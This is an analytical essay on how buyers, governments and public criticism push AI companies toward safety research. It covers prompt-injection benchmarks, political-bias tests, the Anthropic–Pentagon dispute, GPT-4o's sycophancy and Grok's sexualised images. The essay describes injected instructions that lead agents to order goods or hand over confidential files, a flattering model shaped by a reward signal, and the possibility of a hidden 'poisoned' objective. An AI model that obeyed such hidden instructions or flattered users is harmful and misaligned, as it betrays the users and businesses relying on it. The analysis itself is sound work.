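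The largest gap is research that companies never publish. Strauss and colleagues saw some evidence that published work on generative AI declined generally between 2023 and 2024, especially steeply at Google DeepMind. *On closed-door AI safety research* cites an April 2025 *Financial Times* report that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month delay for "strategic" papers on generative AI. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad.

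Companies can have good reasons not to publish safety research. A paper on a successful attack may teach others to repeat it, which is why Delaney and colleagues thought robustness research was especially likely to stay private. Some safety methods also make models more capable, and publishing them would help less careful developers too. Often the reason is that writing a paper takes time. A senior researcher at Anthropic said staff were generally free to publish but weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it.

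Other reasons for not publishing are more self-interested. A company that sells reliability may not want competitors to learn how it achieves it. It may also hide a method that works but costs too much to use, since outsiders would ask why the company wasn't using it. *On closed-door AI safety research* raises these possibilities but says that it is partly speculative and that the innocent explanations probably account for most unpublished work.

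Companies probably withhold some kinds of research more than others, which would skew the shares in the 2024 table. Calvin French-Owen, who used to work at OpenAI, wrote in July 2025 that most of its safety work was unpublished and that the work focused on practical risks, such as hate speech, political bias, self-harm, biological weapons and prompt injection, in which hidden instructions make an AI agent act against its user. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said that the company published most of its research relevant to existential risk. These two accounts suggest that published papers understate the work prompted by customers and bad publicity. But Steven Adler, another former OpenAI employee, had met resistance to publishing research that drew attention to extreme risks, so some of that work is missing as well.

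A company that expects stricter safety laws may also keep a useful method secret so that it can comply sooner than its rivals. There is better evidence of such secrecy among makers of self-driving cars. In 2025, researchers asked people in that industry why companies were reluctant to share crash data, and the interviewees described safety knowledge as private and a competitive edge for their companies.

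## Prompt injection tests for business buyers

A company can compete on safety through secrecy, but it can also publish its results if they are good and customers care about them. Anthropic, for example, reports how often attackers can hijack its AI agents through hidden instructions, known as prompt injection, and compares some of the results with its competitors'. The most likely audience is businesses, which lose money or data when such an attack succeeds.

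### What businesses ask for

Before a large business buys software that will handle its data, its security staff usually send the supplier a questionnaire. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes a standard one for cloud services, with 261 yes-or-no questions on topics such as encryption, staff access to customers' data and recovery after an outage. In 2025 it added a version for AI, which covers nine kinds of threat. They include model theft, data leaks, service failures and manipulation of a model by outsiders, including through prompt injection. All nine mainly threaten the supplier or its customers, and the list does not include customers using the model to harm other people.

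Suppliers can answer many such questions at once with an auditor's report or a certificate. For a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm checks a company's controls against criteria set by the professional body of American accountants. The security criteria are required, and the company can add others on uptime, confidentiality, privacy and correct processing of data. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, is specific to AI. To certify a company under it, an outside certifier checks that the company has procedures for assessing and managing the risks of its AI systems.

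ISO/IEC 42001 comes closest to covering catastrophic risk, because it requires a company to consider the consequences for society as well as for its customers. But the company chooses how to do so, and the standard sets no limit on a model's capabilities. A developer could obtain the certificate without testing whether its model helps people build biological weapons.

Contracts follow the same priorities. In their standard business terms, OpenAI and Anthropic promise not to train models on customers' data by default and to defend customers against some copyright claims. Larger customers can also get commitments on uptime. Both companies promise much less about accuracy, and customers have to check the model's answers themselves. To address catastrophic misuse, the companies require buyers to agree not to use the model to develop weapons. Governments negotiate their own terms, and an insurer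 may set conditions for a policy, but an ordinary company has little reason to ask for more.

### An order for forty lemon cakes

Suppose an office manager asks an AI agent to compare five caterers and order lunch for a meeting. One caterer's website contains an instruction, invisible to human visitors, for AI assistants to add forty lemon cakes to every order. The agent reads the page to find the prices and orders the cakes. It received the manager's request and the caterer's page as text, and it failed to recognise that only the manager was entitled to give it instructions.

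Ordinary security software is not much help against prompt injection because it has no fixed pattern to look for. Carter Rees, an AI executive at Reputation, told the technology news site VentureBeat that an injected phrase can look innocuous and has nothing in common with known malicious programs.

Other attacks could do the office far more harm than a bill for cakes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 gives the example of an email with hidden instructions for the agent to send out a company's recent internal messages. The danger is greatest when an agent can both read private data and act on the user's behalf. An attacker doesn't need to pick a victim, because one text on a public web page can affect any agent that reads it.

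Prompt injection puts the buyer's money, files and accounts at risk. The attacker may be impossible to find, and standard contract terms limit what suppliers will pay. This makes prompt injection a good test case for market pressure.

Such attacks also work on real products. In January 2026, the security firm PromptArmor showed that a document with hidden instructions could make Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, hand over a user's confidential files. Anthropic had launched Cowork only days earlier. According to VentureBeat, the attack needed no human approval and worked even with Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model.

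### From 63% to 2%, on different tests

Prompt injection tests usually measure the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that achieve their aim. The table gives the best-known results for four Anthropic models. The results for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 and 4.8 come from VentureBeat, which took them from Anthropic's system cards, and the rest come from the Opus 5 system card.

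| Model | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Older benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan | 4.7% after 1 attempt, 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Writing code | 0% after 200 attempts |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Operating a computer through its screen | 17.8% after 1 attempt, 78.6% after 200 (57.1% with safeguards) |
| Opus 4.8, May 2026 | Browsing the web | 31.5% of attempts (0.5% with safeguards) |
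| Opus 5, July 2026 | Browsing the web | 3.7% of attempts (0% with safeguards) |
| Opus 5, July 2026 | Newer benchmark by Gray Swan | 0.2% after 1 attempt, 2.0% after 15 |

The tests differ in their tasks, attackers, number of attempts and safeguards, so the figures in the last column don't form a single series showing progress from 63% to 2%.

The number of attempts alone makes a large difference. If each attack on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be

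1 − (1 − 0.047)^k

after k attempts, which is about 38% for 10 attempts and over 99% for 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. The likely reason is that some situations are easy to exploit while others resist almost everything, so a single-attempt rate can't tell a buyer how the model will hold up against a persistent attacker.

Some of the percentages also come from very few scenarios. The July version of the screen-operation test had 14, and 78.6% and 57.1% match 11 and 8 successes out of 14. If the February test was the same size, the safeguards protected Opus 4.6 in three more scenarios. Anthropic later found that Opus 4.8 failed in 7 of the 14 scenarios without safeguards and in 8 with them, a difference presumably due to chance.

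The results for coding look especially odd as a series. Attacks succeeded 0% of the time against Opus 4.6, 7.03% against Opus 4.8 and 0.56% against Opus 5. Part of the rise was a real decline in resistance, because VentureBeat notes that Anthropic reported a worse result for Opus 4.8 than for Opus 4.7. But the attacker can also change. Anthropic uses Shade, an automated tool from Gray Swan that learns from its failed attacks. For the July test, Shade first practised on earlier models and then attacked the new ones 200 times in each of the same 40 scenarios. Opus 5 resisted more than 99% of these attempts, but at least one attack succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios.

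For the browser test, professional attackers wrote injections for 129 web environments that the models had not seen in training, and made ten attempts in each. Of these 1,290 attempts, about 406 succeeded against Opus 4.8 and about 48 against Opus 5 when neither model had extra safeguards. Anthropic then repeated the test with "auto mode", which scans incoming material for hidden instructions and blocks dangerous actions by the agent. An attack has to get past both safeguards, and none did against Opus 5.

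Attacks succeeded in none of the 129 scenarios. This is a very good result, but it doesn't mean the risk is zero. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of what agents encounter, the true share of vulnerable ones could be as high as about 2.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. The safeguards also matter as much as the model. In May, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded 0.5% of the time with the safeguards then in place. When Anthropic tested it again in July with auto mode, the rate was 0.08%, or one success in 1,290 attempts.

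Buyers therefore need to know which safeguards they are getting. Claude Cowork always checks incoming material but checks actions only in auto mode. Anthropic's browser results omit the setting with one check, so customers who don't use auto mode can't look up the rate that applies to them. VentureBeat warns that Anthropic's models come without the full set of safeguards in its own products, so businesses that build their own agents on these models have even more to do. The supplier does the general safety work and the client has to add the rest, much as in Tsoy's model of the travel agencies.

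The July card gives the fairest comparison between models because Anthropic ran Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on the same tests. With extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it acts, and without safeguards, the attack success rate in the browser fell from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 3.7% for Opus 5. It fell from 7.14% to 0.54% in operating a computer and from 7.03% to 0.56% in coding. On Gray Swan's newer benchmark, where Opus 4.8 was already hard to attack, the chance of a success within 15 attempts fell less, from 5.5% to 2.0%.

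More capable models aren't always harder to hijack. Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers at least as capable overall as Opus 5, had an attack success rate of 29.7% in the browser without safeguards. Sonnet 5, which is less capable than Opus 5 on most tasks, had the lowest rate, at 0.93%. But Mythos 5 did well on Gray Swan's newer benchmark, with a rate of 2.6% after 15 attempts.

Anthropic changed the test conditions again for its September 2026 models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. When a safeguard in Anthropic's products blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 may answer in place of Fable 5.1, and the injection tests now include this substitution. This makes the tests closer to what customers experience, but a result for Fable 5.1 may partly reflect Opus 4.8, which was much easier to hijack than Opus 5. The card for Fable 5.2, released in November,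 again has a section on prompt injection, as shown in Mowshowitz's review of the card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### What OpenAI, Google and Meta publish

OpenAI's disclosures are narrower. It reported one test in its April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, of known attacks through "connectors", which link the model to other services. GPT-5.5 scored 0.963 out of 1, down from 0.998 for the previous model. If the score is the share of attacks that failed, the share that succeeded rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. Google described Gemini 3 as more resistant to prompt injection than earlier models but gave no attack success rates in its model card. Meta tested LlamaFirewall, a set of protective programs, on 97 tasks from a public benchmark and reported that it cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.75%. VentureBeat, which compared the four companies' documents, points out that Meta's figures measure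 the protective programs and not a model in the kind of product a business would use.

The system cards don't cover everything a company studies. Google's model card contains no success rates, but Google DeepMind published a long paper on prompt injection in May 2025, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*.

Gray Swan's newer benchmark allows a direct comparison of models from different companies. The firm developed it with British and American government institutes, Anthropic and other AI developers. It contains 28 scenarios in which an attack could cause irreversible harm, such as deleted data or an unintended payment. The organisers selected 1,130 attacks from a public competition, all of which had worked on many different models. Anthropic reports that the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% for its own Opus 5, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for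 Sol, the most capable version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Two other versions of GPT-5.6 did worse, at 30.4% and 43.9%.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in publishing this comparison, but the set-up doesn't seem to favour its models. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards, while competitors' models ran as publicly available, possibly with safeguards. It also warned that the result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was not comparable, because participants in the competition had developed attacks against that model.

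Few suppliers publish these figures, which is puzzling if buyers want them. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why sellers should find it hard to withhold information about quality. Suppose buyers know that every supplier has a figure and can trust any figure a supplier publishes. The supplier with the best figure will publish it. Buyers then assume that the others are worse, so the second-best supplier publishes too, and this continues until only the worst has nothing to gain by publishing.

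The argument fails if buyers can't compare the figures. A hurried buyer could read OpenAI's 0.963 as 96% safe and Anthropic's 31.5% as a serious failure, although OpenAI used known attacks and Anthropic hired professionals to invent new ones. A supplier may therefore look worse because it tested its model more severely. VentureBeat used the 31.5% as a headline figure, even though its article praised Anthropic for publishing it. No common standard exists to prevent this.

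Suppliers may also keep their results unpublished because they show them to large customers in confidence, or because they fear that details would help attackers. The second reason is weak for a success rate alone, which gives an attacker very little information. The simplest explanation is that most buyers don't yet refuse to sign without the figures. VentureBeat advised buyers to demand a success rate for each type of use and to require suppliers to test with an attacker that adapts, which suggests that buyers don't routinely do this already.

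### Customers or the company's own agents

The reasons companies give for this testing suggest that they do it for their products. Anthropic calls preventing prompt injection one of its highest priorities for deploying agents securely, and says it is strengthening the safeguards in its products to protect users. It developed the browser test to measure products such as Claude Cowork. It stopped using Gray Swan's older benchmark partly because its models did so well that the results no longer helped to compare them with competitors' models. Anthropic probably wants such comparisons because it is thinking about the market.

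None of these statements shows that a customer asked for the research. In February 2026, VentureBeat wrote that procurement teams were starting to ask suppliers for figures on the security of agents, but it didn't name any of the teams. Anthropic doesn't seem to treat the results as its main sales argument. Boris Cherny, who created its programming agent Claude Code, said Opus 5's resistance to prompt injection excited him more than any of its benchmark scores. But he also called the result "a bit buried in the system card" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

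Anthropic would need protection against prompt injection even if it had no customers, so self-protection is a good rival explanation for these tests. Its staff use its agents for sensitive work, and they had Opus 4.6 debug the software the company was using to evaluate that same model. If an outsider's text hijacked such an agent, Anthropic might lose its own code or unreleased research.

The timing doesn't show which of the two explanations is right. Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, when chatbots could do little more than produce text. The danger grew once agents could send messages and spend money, and AI companies began to use agents themselves at about the time they began to sell them. Comparing companies doesn't help much either, because all the leading developers both use and sell agents.

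The choice of tests is more informative. Anthropic's internal needs could easily explain the research on coding agents. They don't explain as well why it runs a browser test inside a product for office workers, and they don't explain why it publishes its results next to its competitors'. The wish to keep or win customers probably explains much of the product testing and most of the publicity. Anthropic might well have done the basic research on making models resistant to prompt injection without that incentive.

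Legal duties seem to have played a smaller part. In January 2026 an American government institute asked for information on how to secure AI agents, but the request doesn't oblige anyone to run tests. Prompt injection is not one of the four systemic risks that the EU's Code of Practice singles out, although it could contribute to some of them.

Anthropic has also kept making the tests harder. It switched from an older benchmark, on which its models scored nearly perfectly, to one on which they still fail. This is what one would expect if the pressure is continuing, whether from customers or from the company's own needs. OpenAI also seems to expect a long effort. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

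### When the customer is the attacker

People who never signed a contract also benefit from this work. A hospital's agent may have access to patients' records, and a bank's agent to the accounts of people who don't know which AI model the bank uses. Attackers could also use a hijacked agent to send fraudulent messages to strangers. The check on an agent's actions may be useful beyond prompt injection, because it can also block dangerous actions that result from the model's own mistakes.

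In all these tests, the user is honest and the attacker is somebody else. Results are more mixed when the customer wants to do harm. Anthropic tested Claude Code with 61 malicious requests, such as requests for help with malware, and found that Opus 5 refused 89.0% of the time. Opus 4.8 had refused 89.4% of the time, so refusals didn't improve, even though the two models differed greatly in their resistance to prompt injection. On harmful tasks that involve operating a computer, refusals rose from 81.7% to 93.75%, mostly because Opus 5 was less willing to collect information on private individuals or produce fraudulent documents.

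Neither test included all the safeguards that Anthropic uses in practice, and a refusal rate isn't directly comparable to an attack success rate. Still, a bank has much more reason to press its supplier about hijacked agents than about malware that other customers might write.

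## Political bias tests and military contracts

Governments also buy AI, and they may ask for things that a bank would not. Since the summer of 2025, the US government has used its contracts to press AI companies for models without a political slant and for the freedom to use them for any lawful military purpose. New research followed the first demand, and the second made an existing safeguard very expensive for the company that insisted on it.

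### A purchasing rule about neutrality

On July 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order that directs federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions accurately and indicate when an answer is uncertain. "Ideological neutrality" forbids slanting answers in favour of "ideological dogmas", and the only dogma named in the order is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). One of its examples is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, such as Vikings, in generated images.

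The order doesn't regulate what companies sell to private customers, so a developer that does no business with federal agencies can ignore it. In this respect it works like a demand from any other buyer, but it applies to nearly the whole civilian government at once. New contracts must include the principles, and a supplier that violates them and doesn't fix the problem has to pay for the removal of its model.

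The White House budget office issued the purchasing guidance on December 11, 2025, as *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). It requires less than the order might suggest. Agencies must request the supplier's rules on acceptable use, a system card or similar document, guides for users, and a way to report biased answers. Large developers already have most of these. Agencies can choose whether to ask for the results of the supplier's own bias tests. Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance for letting suppliers evaluate themselves. Agencies can also ask whether the supplier changed its model to comply with a foreign government's regulations, so a company may have to tell an American agency what it did for European regulators.

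### How OpenAI and Anthropic measured bias

By then two companies had published tests. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) appeared on October 9, eleven weeks after the order. OpenAI wrote roughly 500 questions on 100 topics, from immigration to parenting. It worded the questions on each topic in five ways: neutral, mildly liberal, mildly conservative, emotionally charged liberal, and emotionally charged conservative. One charged question on border policy began "Our country is being invaded".

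GPT-5, in its reasoning mode, graded each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1, checking for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing to answer without good reason. The most biased older model scored 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Charged liberal questions drew more biased answers than charged conservative ones.

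OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real conversations and estimated that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed any sign of political bias. That figure understates how often bias appears in political answers, because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one answer in a hundred touched on politics, 0.01% of all answers would be 1% of the political ones. The model that graded the answers was also one of the models being tested.

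Anthropic's test, *Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025), followed on November 13. It used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair covers the same subject from opposite political sides, such as a request to defend Democratic healthcare policy and a request to defend Republican healthcare policy. A model that writes three careful paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other gets a low score for even-handedness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses.

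| Model | Developer | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | 97% |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 94% |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 66% |

Anthropic ran its own models with their standing instructions, which tell them to be even-handed, and ran GPT-5 without any. This may explain part of GPT-5's lower score, although Gemini had no such instructions either and came first. The choice of grader seems to matter less. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of judgements about even-handedness, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time. Still, two models trained on much the same text could agree because they share a slant.

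Neither test measures whether the answers are true. A model that wrote two equally fluent and false essays could get full marks on Anthropic's test, so the test has little to do with the order's first principle. It doesn't quite match the second one either. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) pointed out that the order's definition of bias favours the government's position on contested issues such as DEI. Anthropic's test, by contrast, penalises a slant in either direction.

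### Whether the order prompted the tests

Neither company named the order as a reason. OpenAI wrote that people use ChatGPT to learn and need to trust its objectivity, and Anthropic wanted people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair. Fortune (2025), however, presented Anthropic's announcement as a response to a political climate in which the administration was campaigning against "woke AI".

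Timing is the only evidence that the order prompted the tests, and it is ambiguous. Anthropic had trained its models to be even-handed since early 2024 and had reported on political bias for each new model since February 2025, five months before the order. In November it added an automated version that could cover thousands of requests cheaply. On July 15, eight days before Trump signed the order, OpenAI announced in *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025) that it was developing new bias tests, though the company may have known that something like the order was coming.

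Ordinary customers also gave the companies a reason to test for political bias. Harrison (2025) describes a Stanford study, from before the order, in which both Republicans and Democrats thought popular models leaned left on contentious topics. Users also tended to trust answers more when they were more neutral. The order may well have led the companies to publish sooner or encouraged them to publicise their results, but it didn't start the work.

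Anthropic may also have influenced the December guidance, which gives "prompt pairs" on political topics as its example of a bias test. Anthropic had published that method four weeks earlier.

Both companies intended to keep testing. OpenAI promised improvements over the following months, and Anthropic released its test for anyone to use. But continued testing won't reveal much about the order's influence while the guidance is in force, which will be until December 2027 unless the budget office changes the date. A better indication will be whether the companies still publish such results after the guidance expires.

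If the order did speed things up, it did so on an easy task. The companies already knew how to ask a model political questions, and an AI grader costs little compared with a team of biologists. A large buyer probably can't get an answer within months to a question nobody knows how to study.

A buyer's questions may also differ from researchers' priorities. Political slant matters in a product that so many people use, but it falls outside the large-scale accidents and misuse that Delaney and colleagues counted. The order treats "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" as part of the ideology it opposes. It also condemns discrimination by race or sex, so a company can still test whether a hiring tool treats women unfairly, though the guidance doesn't specifically ask for that test.

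### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

The neutrality guidance doesn't bind military and intelligence systems. For those systems, the government wanted a supplier to remove restrictions. Much of what the public knows about the negotiations comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", which broadly means letting an AI system attack people without a human decision. These limits were only contractual, and Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude or enforce the limits by technical means.

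In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, based his argument partly on how the company trains and tests its models. He wrote that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that in surveillance it might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Better test results wouldn't settle the other objections, because Amodei also argued that existing law doesn't account for the surveillance AI makes possible, and the company appealed to its founding values.

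On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that the concerns were "understandable" but that other suppliers had never raised them. If Anthropic didn't give in within three days, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Together, the threats treated Claude as both essential and a danger to national security.

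Anthropic refused. On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The Defense Department formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on March 3. That label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments, according to *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026).

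### The security argument and the two rulings

The Pentagon has said that it doesn't intend to use Claude for either purpose, as NTD reported in *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. It objects to a supplier having a say in the matter. Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, testified that Anthropic's leaders had suggested the military could call them in real time to ask for an exception. A commander in the middle of an attack would have little time for such a call. Thayer (2026), who filed a brief for the government, makes a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but thinks a supplier creates dangerous uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses.

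The government also argued that Anthropic might sabotage its own product. Michael first warned that the company could switch Claude off or alter it during an operation. After Anthropic showed that it cannot reach a model once the military has installed it, the government argued instead that a future version might arrive "poisoned". This worry has some technical basis. Anthropic's own research with deliberately flawed models shows that a developer can give a model a hidden objective, and the Pentagon's tests of each new version might miss one. But every supplier could do the same, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Its remaining argument was that it didn't trust Anthropic. In May its lawyer told the appeals court that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government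 doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic's lawyer replied that a customer who doesn't trust a supplier can stop buying from it.

The California court largely agreed with Anthropic on August 27, 2026. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had given it no fair chance to respond, and had no good evidence of a sabotage risk. Michael had emailed Amodei about a new contract the day after the designation, writing "I think we are very close here", and this counted against him. The court set the designation aside but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

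That ruling covered only one of two designations. The Pentagon had made the other under a second law, and Anthropic had to challenge it before a federal appeals court in Washington, according to the company's appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026). On September 25 that court ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing the continued use of Claude as a national-security risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). It also held that weighing the risks of a new technology was the defense secretary's responsibility, according to Clearinghouse's summary of *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

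One designation can fall while the other stands because they were made under different laws, but the judges also disagreed about whether the government had violated the Constitution. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote in late November that the court would probably agree to do so, because it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain.

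### What a refusal can cost

An ordinary customer that dislikes a safeguard can take its business elsewhere, but Hegseth also tried to take away Anthropic's business with other customers. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million, but Anthropic told the California court that the government's measures together could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The government offered no evidence against that estimate. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, warns of uncertainty for other contractors too.

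Anthropic has kept its two limits so far despite the pressure, but the pressure may still discourage the research behind such limits. A supplier that tests its model for autonomous warfare and gets a bad result must either accept a use it considers unsafe or risk a dispute like this one, and it can avoid that choice by never running the test. There is no evidence that any company has skipped a test for this reason, and Hegseth's remark about other suppliers shows only that they hadn't raised the issue with him.

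The Pentagon has its own reasons to pay for some of this research. A weapon that picks the wrong target can kill American soldiers or waste an attack, so the military wants reliability even if it rejects a supplier's limits. It has less reason to study the harm from mass surveillance, because that harm falls on the people being watched. A more accurate model could even increase it.

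## The flattering ChatGPT update, the Grok images and public safety grades

When a government uses AI to watch people, those people can't cancel its contract with the AI company, but they can complain in public. Concern for reputation might therefore lead companies to study risks that buyers ignore. However, a company can also respond to critics without doing any research, by switching off a feature or publishing a document.

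### An update that users liked too much

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and published a detailed explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on May 2.

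In one stage of training, the model writes answers, OpenAI scores them with several "reward signals", and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had limited sycophancy.

Suppose a user wants to spend their savings on a shop for left-handed scissors. In this invented example, an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 4 in user ratings, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If user ratings make up 10% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, at 7.6 to 6.3. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 7.2 to 6.4, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

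OpenAI's safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users, so a model that was too agreeable to honest users could pass. The new version also did well on tests of general behaviour. Users in a small trial seemed to like it, unsurprisingly, since it was trained partly on users' approval. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' reaction and released a harmful model.

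Afterwards OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said it would block a launch over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if users liked the model. The GPT-5 system card, from August 2025, includes a sycophancy test with conversations that resemble real ones. Lower scores are better, and the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 while the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052. OpenAI had used sycophancy scores as a reward signal in training GPT-5. The card gave no score for emotional dependence, which OpenAI was still researching and described as hard to measure.

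Before the scandal, OpenAI already had projects on emotional reliance and on models that mirror their users, but it hadn't made them part of its release tests. It's uncertain how much bad publicity contributed to the update's withdrawal, which OpenAI attributed to early usage, internal signals and user feedback. Public criticism may have had more influence on how much the company explained. Willison (2025) had called its first explanation "relatively thin" and welcomed the fuller one later that week.

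### Who made xAI restrict Grok

Around the end of 2025, users of the social network X found that Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, would undress people in photographs on request. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between December 25 and January 1. More than half of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those showed women, according to Computer Weekly. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. Most victims weren't customers who could punish xAI by leaving, because someone else had used their photograph and typed the request.

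The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* reports that safety teams at X had repeatedly warned managers that its AI tools could produce sexual images of children or celebrities. The Independent reported that xAI's safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025.

On January 5, 2026, Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X and gave it until January 9 to explain what it was doing to protect users (Ofcom, 2026). On January 9, xAI restricted Grok's image tool on X to paying subscribers. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that lawmakers and victims called this "insulting". The separate Grok app still let people make images without a subscription, according to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). Ofcom opened a formal investigation on January 12. By January 15, X said it had stopped the Grok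 account from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. In a statement quoted by DW, X said it was also blocking users from generating such images where they are illegal.

Grok's users don't seem to have forced these changes. After X announced them, The Independent reported that Grok was sixth among free apps in Apple's US App Store, far higher than in December.

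Regulators probably had an influence. The first restriction came on the day of Ofcom's deadline, although it also followed widespread condemnation. One of the company's blocks also applied only in places where the images are illegal, and a company worried only about its reputation would have had little reason to limit it that way.

The clearest evidence concerns Apple, which wrote in a letter to US senators that X had "substantially resolved its violations" but that the Grok app had not, as quoted by MacTech (2026). Apple rejected an update to the app in January and warned that it might remove the app from its store. It accepted a later version after xAI made more changes, according to The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*. Here a specific demand came before a specific change, though the account is Apple's own. Apple could also act where Ofcom couldn't,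 because British law didn't let the regulator investigate the separate Grok service for producing such images, as Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains. Apple was itself under political pressure, as a letter published by Senator Wyden's office urged Apple and Google to remove both X and Grok from their stores.

The restrictions didn't fully work. Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). In October, Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open without a finding. Ofcom had persuaded X to fix a fault in its age checks that wasn't directly related to the reports about Grok.

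Legal duties hadn't produced adequate research beforehand either. The EU's Digital Services Act requires X to assess the risks of its service, but none of X's three annual reports covered Grok. In one report, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse images as a low risk. Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it was either part of X's service or closely tied to it. The European Commission is investigating, and an EU ban on AI tools that digitally undress people took effect in early December 2026.

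The changes X and xAI announced in January were limits on the product, not research. Wifredo Fernández of xAI wrote in reply to a senator's April 8 letter that the company had "zero tolerance for child sexual exploitation". xAI may have tested its new filters privately, but outside reviewers found no evidence in July that it had a meaningful safety team.

### Grading the companies

Those reviewers worked on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index twice a year to put "reputational pressure" on AI companies.

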